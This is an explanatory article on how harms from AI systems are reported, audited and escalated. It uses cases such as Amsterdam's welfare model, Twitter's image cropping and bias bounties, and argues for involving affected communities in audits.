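# Reporting and escalating harm in AI audits, and the role of affected communities

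## What an AI audit is and how a harm gets reported

An AI audit is an evaluation of an AI system against stated criteria. The auditor reports the findings to the organisation whose system it is (the auditee), the public, a regulator or a court. Employers use AI to screen job applicants, courts use it to score defendants, and welfare offices use it to select claims for investigation. Auditing has become one of the most popular ways to hold the owners of such systems to account. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022), a survey of the field, noted that it still has few agreed standards. A company's announcement that its product passed an audit therefore means little unless readers know who did the audit, which criteria they used and who saw the findings.

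An audit compares an AI system's behaviour with expectations written down beforehand. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that what later happens to the people affected can fall outside the audit's scope. These people include everyone the system's decisions or outputs touch, whether or not they use it or have heard of it. Those exposed to the same harm form an affected community, even if no organisation represents them. They are often the first to know that something has gone wrong, and auditors who never hear from them can pass a system that is harming them.

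### Who does the auditing

First-party auditors work for the auditee. They can read the code, query the data and talk to the engineer who can fix the problem, so in principle nobody is better placed to audit the system. But their employer decides what to do with the findings, and the public seldom sees them. One exception came in 2018, when the public learned that Amazon had dropped a hiring algorithm after its own review found discrimination against women. Internal critics also depend on the auditee for their jobs. Raji and colleagues cite Google, which dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

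Second-party auditors are contractors, and their contract determines how much access they get. That access can be extensive. Two outside researchers, Wilson and Mislove, examined the code of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, and tested it on deliberately biased data. Pymetrics paid for the study, and several of its employees co-authored it. When the company marketed the result as a "third-party audit", other researchers objected in an open letter. HireVue, another screening company, hired the consultancy ORCAA and then put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Critics said HireVue had also misrepresented the results. The auditors may have done good work in both cases, but the client controlled how the findings were presented to the public.

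Third-party auditors, such as journalists, academics, campaign groups and some regulators, have no contract with the auditee. In 2016, the investigative newsroom ProPublica showed that a risk score sold by the company Northpointe wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders at a higher rate than white defendants. Third-party auditors can choose their own questions and publish what they find, but those who examine AI products mostly have no access to confidential information. Raji and colleagues looked at audit schemes in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields, and every one gave its auditors some route to such information.

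The labels are ambiguous. Under the older convention, an independent firm that the auditee hires can count as a third party, while a journalist's investigation does not count as an audit. It is more useful to distinguish auditors by whether they have a contract with the auditee, because the contract governs both their pay and their access.

Making an audit independent is not enough to involve the people an AI system affects. Auditors inside a company understandably overlook them, because the company focuses on its users. A firm that sells policing software, for example, pays attention to the police who use it. Residents of the neighbourhoods being watched are not its customers, and they may want something quite different from the product.

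### A model that passed its bias test

Amsterdam's city government began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019. It gave each welfare application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and flagged risky applications for investigation. An investigation can delay money the applicant needs, and according to a city adviser's figures, more than half of investigations find no wrongdoing. The best account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), for which the city gave three newsrooms several versions of the model.

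The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age. Its bias test compared how often the model wrongly flagged people from different groups. The first version failed in May 2022, when applicants from non-Western countries were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as applicants with Western nationalities. The team then reweighted the training data so that past cases in which non-Western applicants had made errors counted for less. In the next test, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at equal rates, and the journalists confirmed this result.

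From April to July 2023 the city tested Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. It also flagged more applications than the city had intended, and was no better than caseworkers at finding the ones that deserved a closer look. The city stopped the pilot in November.

The test was genuine, but a test on stored cases measures errors only among the people in those cases. Investigators had picked out the people in Smart Check's cases and recorded the outcomes themselves. Future applicants may not resemble those people. It is hard to say which part of this did the damage in Amsterdam, but any audit that relies on old records runs the same risk. A bias test also covers only the groups that somebody thought to include. Lighthouse Reports, one of the three newsrooms, found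 that the model wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than those without, and the city replied that its analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

The people who could be harmed by the errors had objected early. The Participation Council, an advisory committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to cut some variables, and then in March 2022 called for an end to the whole experiment. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that bias testing could not have resolved.

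To its credit, Amsterdam measured how its welfare model, Smart Check, treated different groups, let outsiders check the measurements, and stopped the pilot while the damage was still small. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Yet Amsterdam's Smart Check entry on the *Researchworthiness* page of the Dutch government's Algorithm Register still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than current practice "on almost all sensitive characteristics". The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but omits the pilot's findings.

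### An invented benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency handles 40,000 claims a year and its model suspends 2,000 of them. The agency knows which claimants have a first language other than English.

| Claimants' first language | Claims a year | Suspensions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not English | 8,000 | 800 | 10% |
| English | 32,000 | 1,200 | 3.75% |
| All | 40,000 | 2,000 | 5% |

People whose first language is not English make a fifth of the claims but get two-fifths of the suspensions. If the model suspended their claims at the same rate as everyone else's, it would suspend 300 of them instead of 800.

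The gap could come from a real difference in the claims, from a form that people misread, or from the model, so it does not yet show that any suspension was wrong. An auditor with only this table knows little more than where to look, but a claimant knows whether the letter asking for documents arrived and whether she could read it. Such a pattern is plausible. Rotterdam suspended its welfare model after journalists found it biased against several groups, including non-native Dutch speakers.

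### Harm reports, incidents and near misses

A harm report is an account from anyone that an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, whether or not anyone reports it. For example, ten claimants may each report the same faulty update, or nobody may. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them, but notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. The AI Incident Database, a public archive that has collected cases since 2020, also includes them. Its current rules, set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people,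 property or the environment. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, counts something as an incident only if harm occurred. It calls an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to harm an AI hazard. Separate legal definitions cover what a company must report, and these are often narrower.

The database's "near harm" is a bit narrower than an ordinary near miss, because something outside the system has to have prevented the harm. If a robot behaves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects its own odd movement and shuts down, it usually is not. At the invented agency, suppose the model wrongly marks a claim for suspension, and an adviser at a local charity gets the decision reversed before payday. That is near harm under the database's definition and a hazard under the OECD's. If a clerk catches the same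 mistake at a review step built into the agency's process, the database would probably leave it out, though the agency's auditor should still want to hear about it.

Some early records show roughly how many incidents a definition would exclude if it required actual harm. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology coded 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database for the database's *CSETv0* classification. They found that harm had occurred in 41 and that 15 were near misses, and they could not tell for the other 44. A definition requiring actual harm would therefore include between 41 and 85 of the 100 incidents. The sample is old, and the proportions may have changed since.

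Despite its stricter definition, the OECD records far more incidents than the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents in the database for all of 2025. For the OECD's monitor, it gives 435 in January 2026 alone and a six-month average of 326 a month, excluding hazards. That average is about eleven times the database's monthly rate.

The counts differ mainly because the two bodies collect cases differently. The definition also has an effect, but a much smaller one. Human editors review every submission to the database, which improves the records but slows its growth, and its cases lean towards English-language media. The OECD's pipeline runs daily on news in many languages. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. If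 articles about the same event get different labels, the event takes the most common one. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to be treated as a separate event, which raises the count.

Neither number measures how much harm AI does. Both depend on what gets published, and *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) warns that the database overrepresents cases that grab attention. One record can also cover many injuries. If a newspaper reported on claimants the invented agency had wrongly cut off, the database might gain one incident. If a university published a study of the 10% and 3.75% rates without individual cases, the editors would file it as an "issue", and the incident count would not change. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an unsolved question.

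### From harm to remedy

Suppose a claimant at the invented agency has her payments stopped by mistake. For her experience to change anything, someone has to notice the harm, report it, triage the report, investigate, escalate, provide a remedy and apply the lesson in the next audit. The process can fail at any of these steps.

The claimant first has to notice that a system was involved, and people often never find out. Lighthouse Reports investigated a large European city where an automated system put hundreds of welfare recipients a year under investigation. Few of them realised that it had scored them on matters as private as their mental health history and the languages they spoke. Our claimant gets a letter saying that her payments have stopped, and may well blame her own paperwork. Costanza-Chock and colleagues therefore recommend telling people when they are subject to such a system.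 Automated monitoring will not catch every harm that people like her fail to report. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services, which have plenty of monitoring, where humans still reported 38.3% of incidents. They argue that where the effects are spread thinly over many people, detection can depend entirely on reports from those people.

If she does suspect the model, she needs a reporting channel, which is a route to someone who has a duty to read and answer her report. Many organisations have a help desk for customers but no channel for people who never chose to use the product. A form available only in English would exclude the very claimants with the 10% suspension rate. Under-reporting, the gap between the harms that occur and those that people report, looks the same as good performance from inside the agency.

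Triage means sorting reports by severity and urgency and assigning each to someone. The likely failure here is that a clerk files the report under "late payment" without noting that a model made the decision, and the report joins a queue of other small complaints that nobody compares.

An investigator then has to work out the cause. That takes technical records, such as the model version, the inputs and the score, and organisational records, such as who approved the last change and what safeguards were supposed to apply. If nobody kept these records, the investigation ends without finding the cause. It can also fail if it is too narrow, because someone who examines a single suspension may find it defensible and close the file without comparing the two groups.

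Escalation means passing the matter to a person or body with more power to act. The clerk can reinstate one claim but cannot switch off the model, and the manager who can may not want to hear about the problem. Raji and colleagues cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

A remedy has to reach the claimant, and it should also reach others in her position. Agencies find it much easier to repay only the person who complained, but then the model keeps suspending claims for the same bad reason, and people who never complained are not repaid.

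Finally, the agency has to give what it learned to the next auditor. This step fails when the auditor's contract covers the model and its test data but not the complaints file. The auditor will then run last year's test again, and the model may well pass.

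## Bringing affected people into an audit

The organisation that commissions an audit also writes the contract, so it can put the complaints file in. It can also give the people who made the complaints a part in the audit and settle how much say they have. (Audits that communities start themselves need no such invitation.)

Social scientists worked with affected people long before anyone audited an algorithm. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) recounts how US civic groups and researchers studied racial discrimination together in the 1940s and 1950s. These partnerships later faded because they were expensive, universities gave little credit for them, and researchers came to prize statistical control. Sending employers fictitious CVs gave researchers more control but showed them less of the hiring process. Of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination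 in hiring, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, although a good deal of discrimination happens after the first callback. An AI audit that tests only a model's output likewise misses what happens afterwards.

### Whom to invite

The *Outreach Plan* from the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab at Data & Society, a US research institute, gives a workable method for listing the people a system affects. The auditor names the system and the technique behind it, such as risk scoring, and searches for evidence that the technique has failed particular groups before. The auditor then asks who would be harmed locally if the same fault persisted, adds any vulnerable local groups that the search missed, and picks at least three to approach.

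At the invented agency, a search on risk scoring and welfare would soon turn up the Rotterdam case and its effect on non-native Dutch speakers, so claimants whose first language is not English go on the list of people to invite. The model's only users are the agency's caseworkers. The non-users include the claimants, the partners and children who depend on payments that may be suspended, and the charity advisers who help get payments restored. A search like this finds only faults that somebody has already documented, so it is worth asking the first people invited who else should be there.

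Each group then needs a representative. The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab looks for organisations (unions, membership bodies or providers of essential services) that have a direct relationship with the people concerned, full-time staff who can support the work, and an interest in policy. These criteria are sensible but favour communities that are already organised. The invented agency should therefore also directly invite some of the people affected by its 800 suspensions. It can post the invitations itself and have the replies go to the auditor, so that the agency never learns who took part.

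### Terms to settle before the first session

People need to know what they can change in an audit before they can judge whether it is worth their time. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025) recommends stating any constraints beforehand and letting people choose whether to take part.

The invented agency has to decide which of five powers to give participants. They might influence the scope, for instance by adding the suspension letter and the phone line to an audit that would have covered only the model. They might choose some of the harms the auditor tests for. They might help interpret the results, which matters because the agency could blame the gap between 10% and 3.75% on claimants' own mistakes. They might propose remedies, such as back payments for everyone the model wrongly suspended. And they might have a right to have the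 report published with their comments attached. The auditor's contract has to include that right too, because a non-disclosure agreement like HireVue's would otherwise override it.

Timing limits what public participation can achieve. Young, Fox and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gear Shift* that the best time for public input on government technology is before procurement begins, when the agency can still decide not to buy. But there is little concrete to discuss that early, as ECNL found in its own work. People invited to audit a running system can describe what happened to them instead of guessing, but by then the agency has spent the money and will be reluctant to hear that the purchase was a mistake.

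On pay, Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), a guide for city staff, lists gift cards for participants, an honorarium for the organisation that brings them, interpreters, childcare and snacks. It allows for two 90-minute sessions with each organisation. If the invented agency worked with three organisations and 12 people from each, participants would spend 108 hours in total. At €25 an hour, that comes to €2,700 before interpreters and honoraria. By comparison, Amsterdam told the journalists who investigated Smart Check that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte, according to the Pulitzer Center. Staff time is probably the larger cost. ECNL's *From theory to practice* (2025) reports that outreach, logistics and gift cards for a series of consultations it ran for the chat platform Discord took far more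 effort than expected. An agency that pays its own claimants also has to make sure the payment does not count as income and reduce their benefit.

The Discord consultations had a funding arrangement worth copying. Discord paid for the venues and participants' time and travel, while outside grants paid for ECNL's own work, so ECNL did not depend on Discord for its income.

Claimants take a risk when they criticise the agency that pays their rent, so they need a written promise that nothing they say will reach their claim file or the fraud team. The auditor should keep the only list of names. Any confidentiality agreement they sign should cover the agency's code and other people's data, and leave claimants free to talk about their own experience and their opinion of the audit.

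Finally, the auditor reports back to the communities that took part. Data & Society recommends sharing the report with them, posting it publicly, and providing a contact point for later questions, which can be an online form as long as somebody monitors it. The most useful format is probably a list of every concern raised, with what the auditor did about each one or why the auditor did nothing.

### Degrees of power

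*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) maps 131 participatory AI projects and draws on two older ways of grading participation. Arnstein's "ladder" separates token consultation from delegated power. Fung's typology classifies participation by who takes part, how they deliberate and what authority they hold. Five degrees of participation are enough for a commissioned audit.

| Degree | What affected people can do | What it costs | What it can change |
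|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Read the findings | Plain writing, translation | Nothing in this audit |
| Consulted | Give views, which the auditor may ignore | A few paid sessions | The list of harms to test |
| Advisory, with a right to a reply | Give written advice that the auditee must answer | Months of meetings, staff time | The tests and the system's design |
| Shared decision | Vote on scope, tests and conclusions | Training, access to confidential material, slower work | What the audit asks and concludes |
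| Veto | Block a named step | Possibly the whole project | Whether the system runs |

A right of reply takes little more effort than consultation and achieves much more, because an organisation that must answer in writing finds it harder to ignore advice quietly. Higher degrees of participation are rarer. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* reflects the same concern in the research literature. More specifically, *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) used publications and interviews with practitioners to show that the people who owned a participatory project kept the authority to decide how others took part. It also raises the question of whether participants should help decide if an AI system exists at all, which would require a veto or something close to it.

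A full veto is hard to defend at a public agency, where a small unelected group could overrule elected politicians. Narrower vetoes are easier to defend. Participants could be allowed to veto any sentence in the report that claims their support, which would hardly burden an honest auditor. They could also be allowed to delay a relaunch until the auditor has tested a specific repair.

### Four methods and what they changed

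Interviews suit people who will not speak in front of strangers, and they can trace one person's case from the letter they received to the rent that went unpaid. The community self-survey of the 1940s and 1950s is an early model. Researchers trained and supported residents, who interviewed other residents in person or by telephone. The groups running the surveys had no civil rights statutes to invoke, so they could use the findings only to persuade. By the 1970s such statutes existed, and the US housing department sponsored large audits in which community groups and local researchers sent people to look for homes. According to Vecchione and colleagues, those audits influenced federal policy.

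Workshops are better for finding ways a system could fail. The South African non-profit Kwanele intended Zuzi, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, to help survivors of gender-based violence get legal support. Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report* (2025) describes two two-hour workshops with 27 people. In the first, participants imagined a character called T who turns to the chatbot after an assault, and worked out what T might ask and what could go wrong. Using a character let survivors draw on what they knew without telling their own stories. In the second, participants tried the chatbot and wrote prompts to expose its faults.

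Participants found that Zuzi got stuck in loops and misread local slang. It told users not to share personal details and then asked for their location. It also advised them to talk to someone they trusted, but some survivors had nobody like that. Participants pointed out that an abuser might be checking the phone, a danger that testing the chatbot's answers would not reveal. Kwanele promised clearer formatting and better definitions of abuse and consent, and discussed asking for less location data, but it made no formal changes during the assessment.

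An advisory panel lasts longer than a workshop, so its members can learn the system and follow it through several versions. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a panel of up to 15 members that spoke for benefit recipients, first saw the welfare model Smart Check in autumn 2021. It got the city to remove variables including age. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the model, but the council did not, and after six months it stopped engaging with the project. The city still tested the model on real applicants. It ended the pilot 20 months after the council had asked it to stop, and the official in charge gave the pilot's bias results as the reason.

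In a participatory impact assessment, assessors ask people to anticipate a system's effects, usually before an organisation adopts it, and report their concerns to the decision-makers. In San José, California, the city was testing cameras on a municipal vehicle to detect objects in the street, including potholes, illegal dumping, tents and vehicles that people were living in. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes how residents asked whether the city would use the detections to punish homeless people or to help them. While the assessment was still under way, *The Guardian* ran a front-page story about the pilot. After the outcry, the city moved away from detecting tents and lived-in vehicles and refocused the project on road safety.

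Young and Kneese worked on the assessment, yet they give the newspaper more credit for the change. Their account is easier to believe because it counts against their own method. The assessment did help, because it had identified road safety as a priority for residents, and the city had an alternative ready when it needed one. The change may also be less complete than it sounds. The City of San José's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot* page still lists abandoned vehicles among the obstructions to detect, and residents might well ask how a camera distinguishes an abandoned van from one that somebody sleeps in.

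An assessment has more force when something the developer wants depends on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022) sets out a process for a proposed NHS platform of medical images. A participatory workshop is one of the steps a developer goes through before the decision on whether to give them access to the data, and publication follows that decision.

### Objections and replies

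Critics use the term "participation-washing" for projects in which an organisation gains legitimacy from people who had no real influence on it. The Amsterdam case gives this criticism some support. The city continued after the council told it to stop, yet it still says on openresearch.amsterdam that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in developing the model. It also says there that the pilot performed better than the old method, with fewer false positives, which is hard to reconcile with what the journalists found. A panel with an agreed role in interpreting the results could have disputed the city's version in the same document.

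The usual reply is that people who know the limits beforehand can refuse. ECNL counts the ability to refuse or dispute as part of meaningful engagement. The council did refuse, and its letter of March 2022 makes it difficult to present its members as supporters of the experiment. The reply holds when a refusal is on the public record, but not when participants have signed away the right to speak or when the organisation can replace them with a friendlier group without outsiders knowing.

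Another objection is that participation takes work from people the system has already harmed, often without pay. Paying them addresses part of this objection, and the cost estimate above suggests that organisations that do not pay can usually afford to. But pay does not prevent the strain of taking part. One person at the Zuzi workshops felt retraumatised by the chatbot's questions, which resembled a police interrogation. Using fictional characters reduces that risk but does not remove it. Auditors can also reduce the burden by asking people only for information they cannot get elsewhere. Claimants should not have to spend an evening working out a suspension rate that the agency could take from its own database.

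Participants may not represent everyone affected. The Zuzi workshops included six survivors of gender-based violence and seven AI researchers and students. Kwanele drew the participants from its own community, the facilitators worked in English, and nobody consulted children, although many of the scenarios involved them. In Amsterdam, about 15 people spoke for a group of welfare recipients that numbered around 35,000 by the end of 2024. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion in that group" for it ever to have agreed.

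How much it matters whether participants are representative depends on what they are doing. An auditor can discover a possible harm from one person who has noticed it. If a single claimant at the invented agency says that the letter makes no sense in her language, the auditor can test the letter on 200 others, and it no longer matters how typical she was. The council's argument that scoring everyone was disproportionate can likewise be judged on its merits, whoever makes it. Representation matters much more when participants accept a trade-off or veto a decision on behalf of others. An auditor who gives people that much power should explain to the rest of the community how they were chosen or, better, let the community elect them.

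Most of what Kwanele's workshops found was specific enough to act on, including the problems with slang, loops and contradictory privacy messages, although engineers complain that such findings are too vague. Other feedback was harder to use. Kwanele's team mainly wanted feedback that its developers could use to improve the model's performance, but some participants doubted that a chatbot was the right tool at all, which developers can't fix with more training data. Structure also helps participants give specific feedback. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), queer community members with no auditing expertise used a list of harm types and guided questions to identify concrete harms, though in hypothetical scenarios rather than deployed systems.

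Findings that engineers cannot use often need a decision from someone else. Kwanele's director should decide whether survivors should be talking to a chatbot, and San José's elected council should decide whether the city should look for tents. Young and Kneese recommend that assessors report directly to senior decision-makers. An auditor can label each finding as a test to run, a repair for the engineers or a decision for a named manager, so that nobody dismisses the findings that need a decision as bad engineering feedback.

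### How to tell real participation in an audit report

Many audit reports will contain a sentence about consulting stakeholders. A reader can check several things behind it.

- The report describes who took part, how many they were, who chose them and who was missing. Data & Society did this for Zuzi, down to the rural survivors it had not reached.
- Participants met before the auditor fixed the tests. If the first session came after the results, they could have changed only the wording.
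- The reader can trace at least one test, finding or remedy back to something a participant raised, and can also find suggestions that the auditor turned down, with reasons.
- The report states what participants were not allowed to influence.
- Disagreement survives in print. If a group of people whose payments a model had stopped all approved of that model, a reader should ask what happened to those who did not.
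- The report gives the pay and its source. The Zuzi case report, good as it is on other points, has no figure for this.
- Some evidence exists outside the report. Mushkani looked for traces such as workshop reports, complaint and appeal channels, and public responses to feedback, and left out projects that had only press releases without operational detail.

At the invented agency, the statement "we engaged with claimant representatives throughout" would satisfy none of these. An entry like this would be much more useful to a reader: "In March, before we chose our tests, four claimants told us they could not understand the suspension letter. We tested it on 200 people, and 90 misread the deadline. The agency has declined to extend the deadline, and the claimants' response is in the appendix."

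## Audits run by users and communities

People sometimes audit an AI system without an invitation from its owner. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a wide screenshot of a video call to show that Zoom's software had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter automatically cropped large pictures for its previews, and the preview cut out the colleague and showed only the lighter-skinned man who had posted the picture. He swapped the positions of the two faces and posted it again, and the preview still showed only him. Thousands of people joined the discussion, and many ran their own tests.

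*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) defines its title term as people detecting, questioning and trying to understand a system's harmful behaviour while using it. Typically someone notices an odd result and tells others, who suggest explanations and test them. If enough people pay attention, the owner may change the system, but many of these audits stop long before that.

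Twitter users tested the image-cropping model methodically. One user put Barack Obama at one end of a long picture and Mitch McConnell, a white senator, at the other. McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that his red tie was the reason, so a user swapped the two men's ties, but McConnell still appeared. Others varied the background and the contrast, or tried cartoon characters and dogs. An engineering lead at Twitter joined in to explain that the cropping did not use facial recognition. The press reported the story, and Twitter apologised and promised to rely less on the model.

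### How well the users' evidence held up

A few examples could not show whether the model favoured white faces in general, so three Twitter employees ran a larger test, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). The model gave each point in a picture a saliency score, which predicted how likely people were to look there, and the software placed the crop around the highest-scoring point. The researchers used photographs of celebrities in four groups (Black women, Black men, white women and white men), put random pairs side by side, and recorded whose photograph contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times for each of the six pairings of groups.

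The model picked white women over Black men 63.5% of the time, whereas a model with no preference would pick each group about half the time. Overall, it favoured white people over Black people, so the users had found a real bias, but it favoured women over men more strongly.

A careful user could also have reached the opposite conclusion. One user ran 92 trials with a standard set of faces on a plain white background, and the model favoured Black faces. Yee and colleagues suspect that the model responded to contrast, which would favour darker skin on a white background and lighter skin on the dark backgrounds common in celebrity photographs. They call this explanation speculative. The cropping method also exaggerated small differences, because it selected the higher-scoring face every time a picture was posted, even if that face scored only slightly higher than its neighbour.

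Another complaint, from January 2019, was that the crop showed women's chests and cut off their heads. It attracted far less attention. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photographs of each sex and found at most three per sex where the crop missed the head, usually because of a number on a sports shirt or a badge. The sample is small, and they call the analysis preliminary.

These were employees testing their own company's product, which is a reason for caution, but they published their code and did not defend the product. They argued that measuring fairness could not address the complaint that people had no say in how their pictures appeared, and recommended dropping this kind of cropping. In May 2021 Twitter began showing photographs of standard shapes uncropped in its mobile timeline. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) largely credits the publicity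 for this change and describes the algorithm as completely removed. That is a slight overstatement, because Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, written after August 2021, describes the company as still working to end its use.

### Yelp and Booking.com

From about 2011, small business owners suspected that the review site Yelp hid their good reviews after they declined to buy advertising. Ratings mattered to them because, in research cited by Shen and colleagues, an extra half-star made restaurants 30–49% more likely to fill their seats. On Yelp's own forums, owners compared which reviews vanished after a sales call, and reviewers posted new ones to see whether they stayed visible. A rival theory was that Yelp's filter treated reviewers with no profile picture and few friends as less trustworthy.

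The owners never proved their case, and their lawsuits failed. (Shen and colleagues put the number of lawsuits at almost 700. But an article they cite for it is about nearly 700 complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer regulator, so the real number of lawsuits is probably much smaller.)

Booking.com guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category found that the site calculated their score as 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could check this by filling in the review form, and a researcher later confirmed it in a formal audit. But the site had no forum, so guests could only warn one another in the text of their reviews, and few people heard about the problem. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1 and let guests set the overall score themselves. Shen and colleagues think the guests' efforts probably led to these changes indirectly.

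Auditors who read complaints to decide what to test should not assume that the most publicized ones are the best supported. Yelp's critics got a lot of publicity without having proof, and Booking.com's critics got almost none even though they had it.

### What company reviews miss

Twitter said it had tested its image cropping for bias before using it. Shen and colleagues describe another company whose team spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software. After release, users pointed out that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. A computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message concerned people from certain countries, such as Lebanon.

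None of these faults is hard to see once somebody has encountered it. The companies' testers may have lacked the background to recognise them, or may not have thought to use the product in the ways that reveal them. Some faults also appear only later, as people find new uses for a system.

The cases collected by Shen and colleagues are good evidence that users find problems that companies miss, but weak evidence of how often they do. Shen and colleagues started with well-known cases and searched news and social media for more, reaching a total of 15. Such a search would rarely find audits that nobody noticed. Several of the people who started these audits were also professors or programmers rather than typical users. Three of the best-known cases (Latanya Sweeney on online adverts, Safiya Noble on Google searches and Joy Buolamwini on facial analysis) began when a researcher ran into the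 problem in her own life and then studied it formally.

Better tools may help people without that training. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a system that lets users compare the pictures an image generator makes from different prompts. Participants often noticed a problem only when they saw two sets side by side. In one comparison, the images for "Pakistani people" were of noticeably worse quality than those for "Indian people". Industry practitioners who read the resulting reports found them specific enough to act on.

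Comparing outputs is harder when a system adapts to each person. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that current methods, including audits by users, can miss harms that develop through a person's interactions with a personalised tool. Someone else who enters the same prompt may never see the problem.

None of these studies gave the same system to experts and to affected people and counted what each group found. Until a study does, it is safer to treat user audits as an addition to expert testing than as a replacement.

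### Twitter's bias bounty

Software companies have long run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. A bias bounty pays outsiders for reporting unfair or harmful behaviour by an AI system. Twitter ran the first publicly known bias bounty in 2021. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision* (2021), Twitter's staff had only weeks to prepare it for DEF CON, a large hacking conference.

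Twitter released the cropping model and its code. Anyone with an account on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, could enter the challenge between July 30 and August 6 (Twitter, *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, 2021). Entrants had to explain the harm and why it mattered, score their own work against Twitter's rubric, and supply code that reproduced the result.

*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes how the four judges scored the entries. They first gave points for the type of harm. Stereotyping earned more than economic harm, for example, and harms from ordinary pictures earned more than those from doctored ones. The judges then multiplied the points according to factors such as severity, the number of people affected and the quality of the evidence.

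The winner of Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty altered faces and found that the model gave higher scores to slim, young, feminine and light-skinned ones. The runner-up showed that it rarely selected people with white hair. Other prizes went to entries showing that it favoured lighter-skinned emojis, and English over Arabic script in memes, and to an entry that avoided the crop by adding a border. Kayser-Bril's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* reports that there were over 30 entries, and that a member of Twitter's ethics team said finding all these biases would have taken them a year. The prize fund totalled $7,000, which Kayser-Bril estimates is about two weeks of a software engineer's wages.

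Twitter said it would use the rubric in its own risk reviews. The contest probably had little effect on the cropping, which the company was already phasing out. The company, now called X, has not held another public contest.

In January 2022 the Algorithmic Justice League, a US group that campaigns against harmful AI, published a report on what such programmes need. The League argued that a bounty is only one part of dealing with harm, because a company also needs "digestive systems" for assessing reports and acting on them. AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms* (2022) lists guaranteed public disclosure among the report's main recommendations. Twitter's contest met some of the League's conditions.

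| What the League asks for | What Twitter's contest offered |
|---|---|
| A process for acting on reports | Four judges, and a promise to use the rubric internally |
| Room for people outside computer science | Open entry, but each entry needed working code |
| Fair pay | $7,000 for five winners and nothing for about 25 others |
| Public disclosure | Entrants could publish after a set delay |
| Protection for people who test without permission | Nothing beyond the contest, where Twitter had given permission |

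The League also criticised the scoring because multiplying by the number of people affected discourages entrants from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. At the invented benefits agency, a fault that cut off 40 speakers of one language would score below a milder fault that delayed payments for thousands. Twitter did not publish the winners' scores, so outsiders could not see how much this mattered. It also did not reward the users who had raised the problem in 2020.

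Bias bounties have remained rare. Kucenko and colleagues searched in November 2024 and found five programmes, all run by US organisations as contests with deadlines. A harm noticed after a contest closes cannot be submitted to it. The largest stated prize fund was $24,000, from the US Department of Defense. Kayser-Bril argues that companies pay much more for security flaws because customers care about security and firms must by law disclose data breaches. People harmed by a biased system are often not customers.

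### Audits that communities lead

In a bounty, each entrant has to build a case alone. The Eticas Foundation, which audits AI systems with civil society groups, thinks this is too much to expect of people who may have little technical training or internet access. In *Community-led AI Audits*, Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum propose that auditors and communities work as partners from the start. The auditor brings technical methods, and the community knows how the system behaves day to day and can reach people who would not talk to an outsider.

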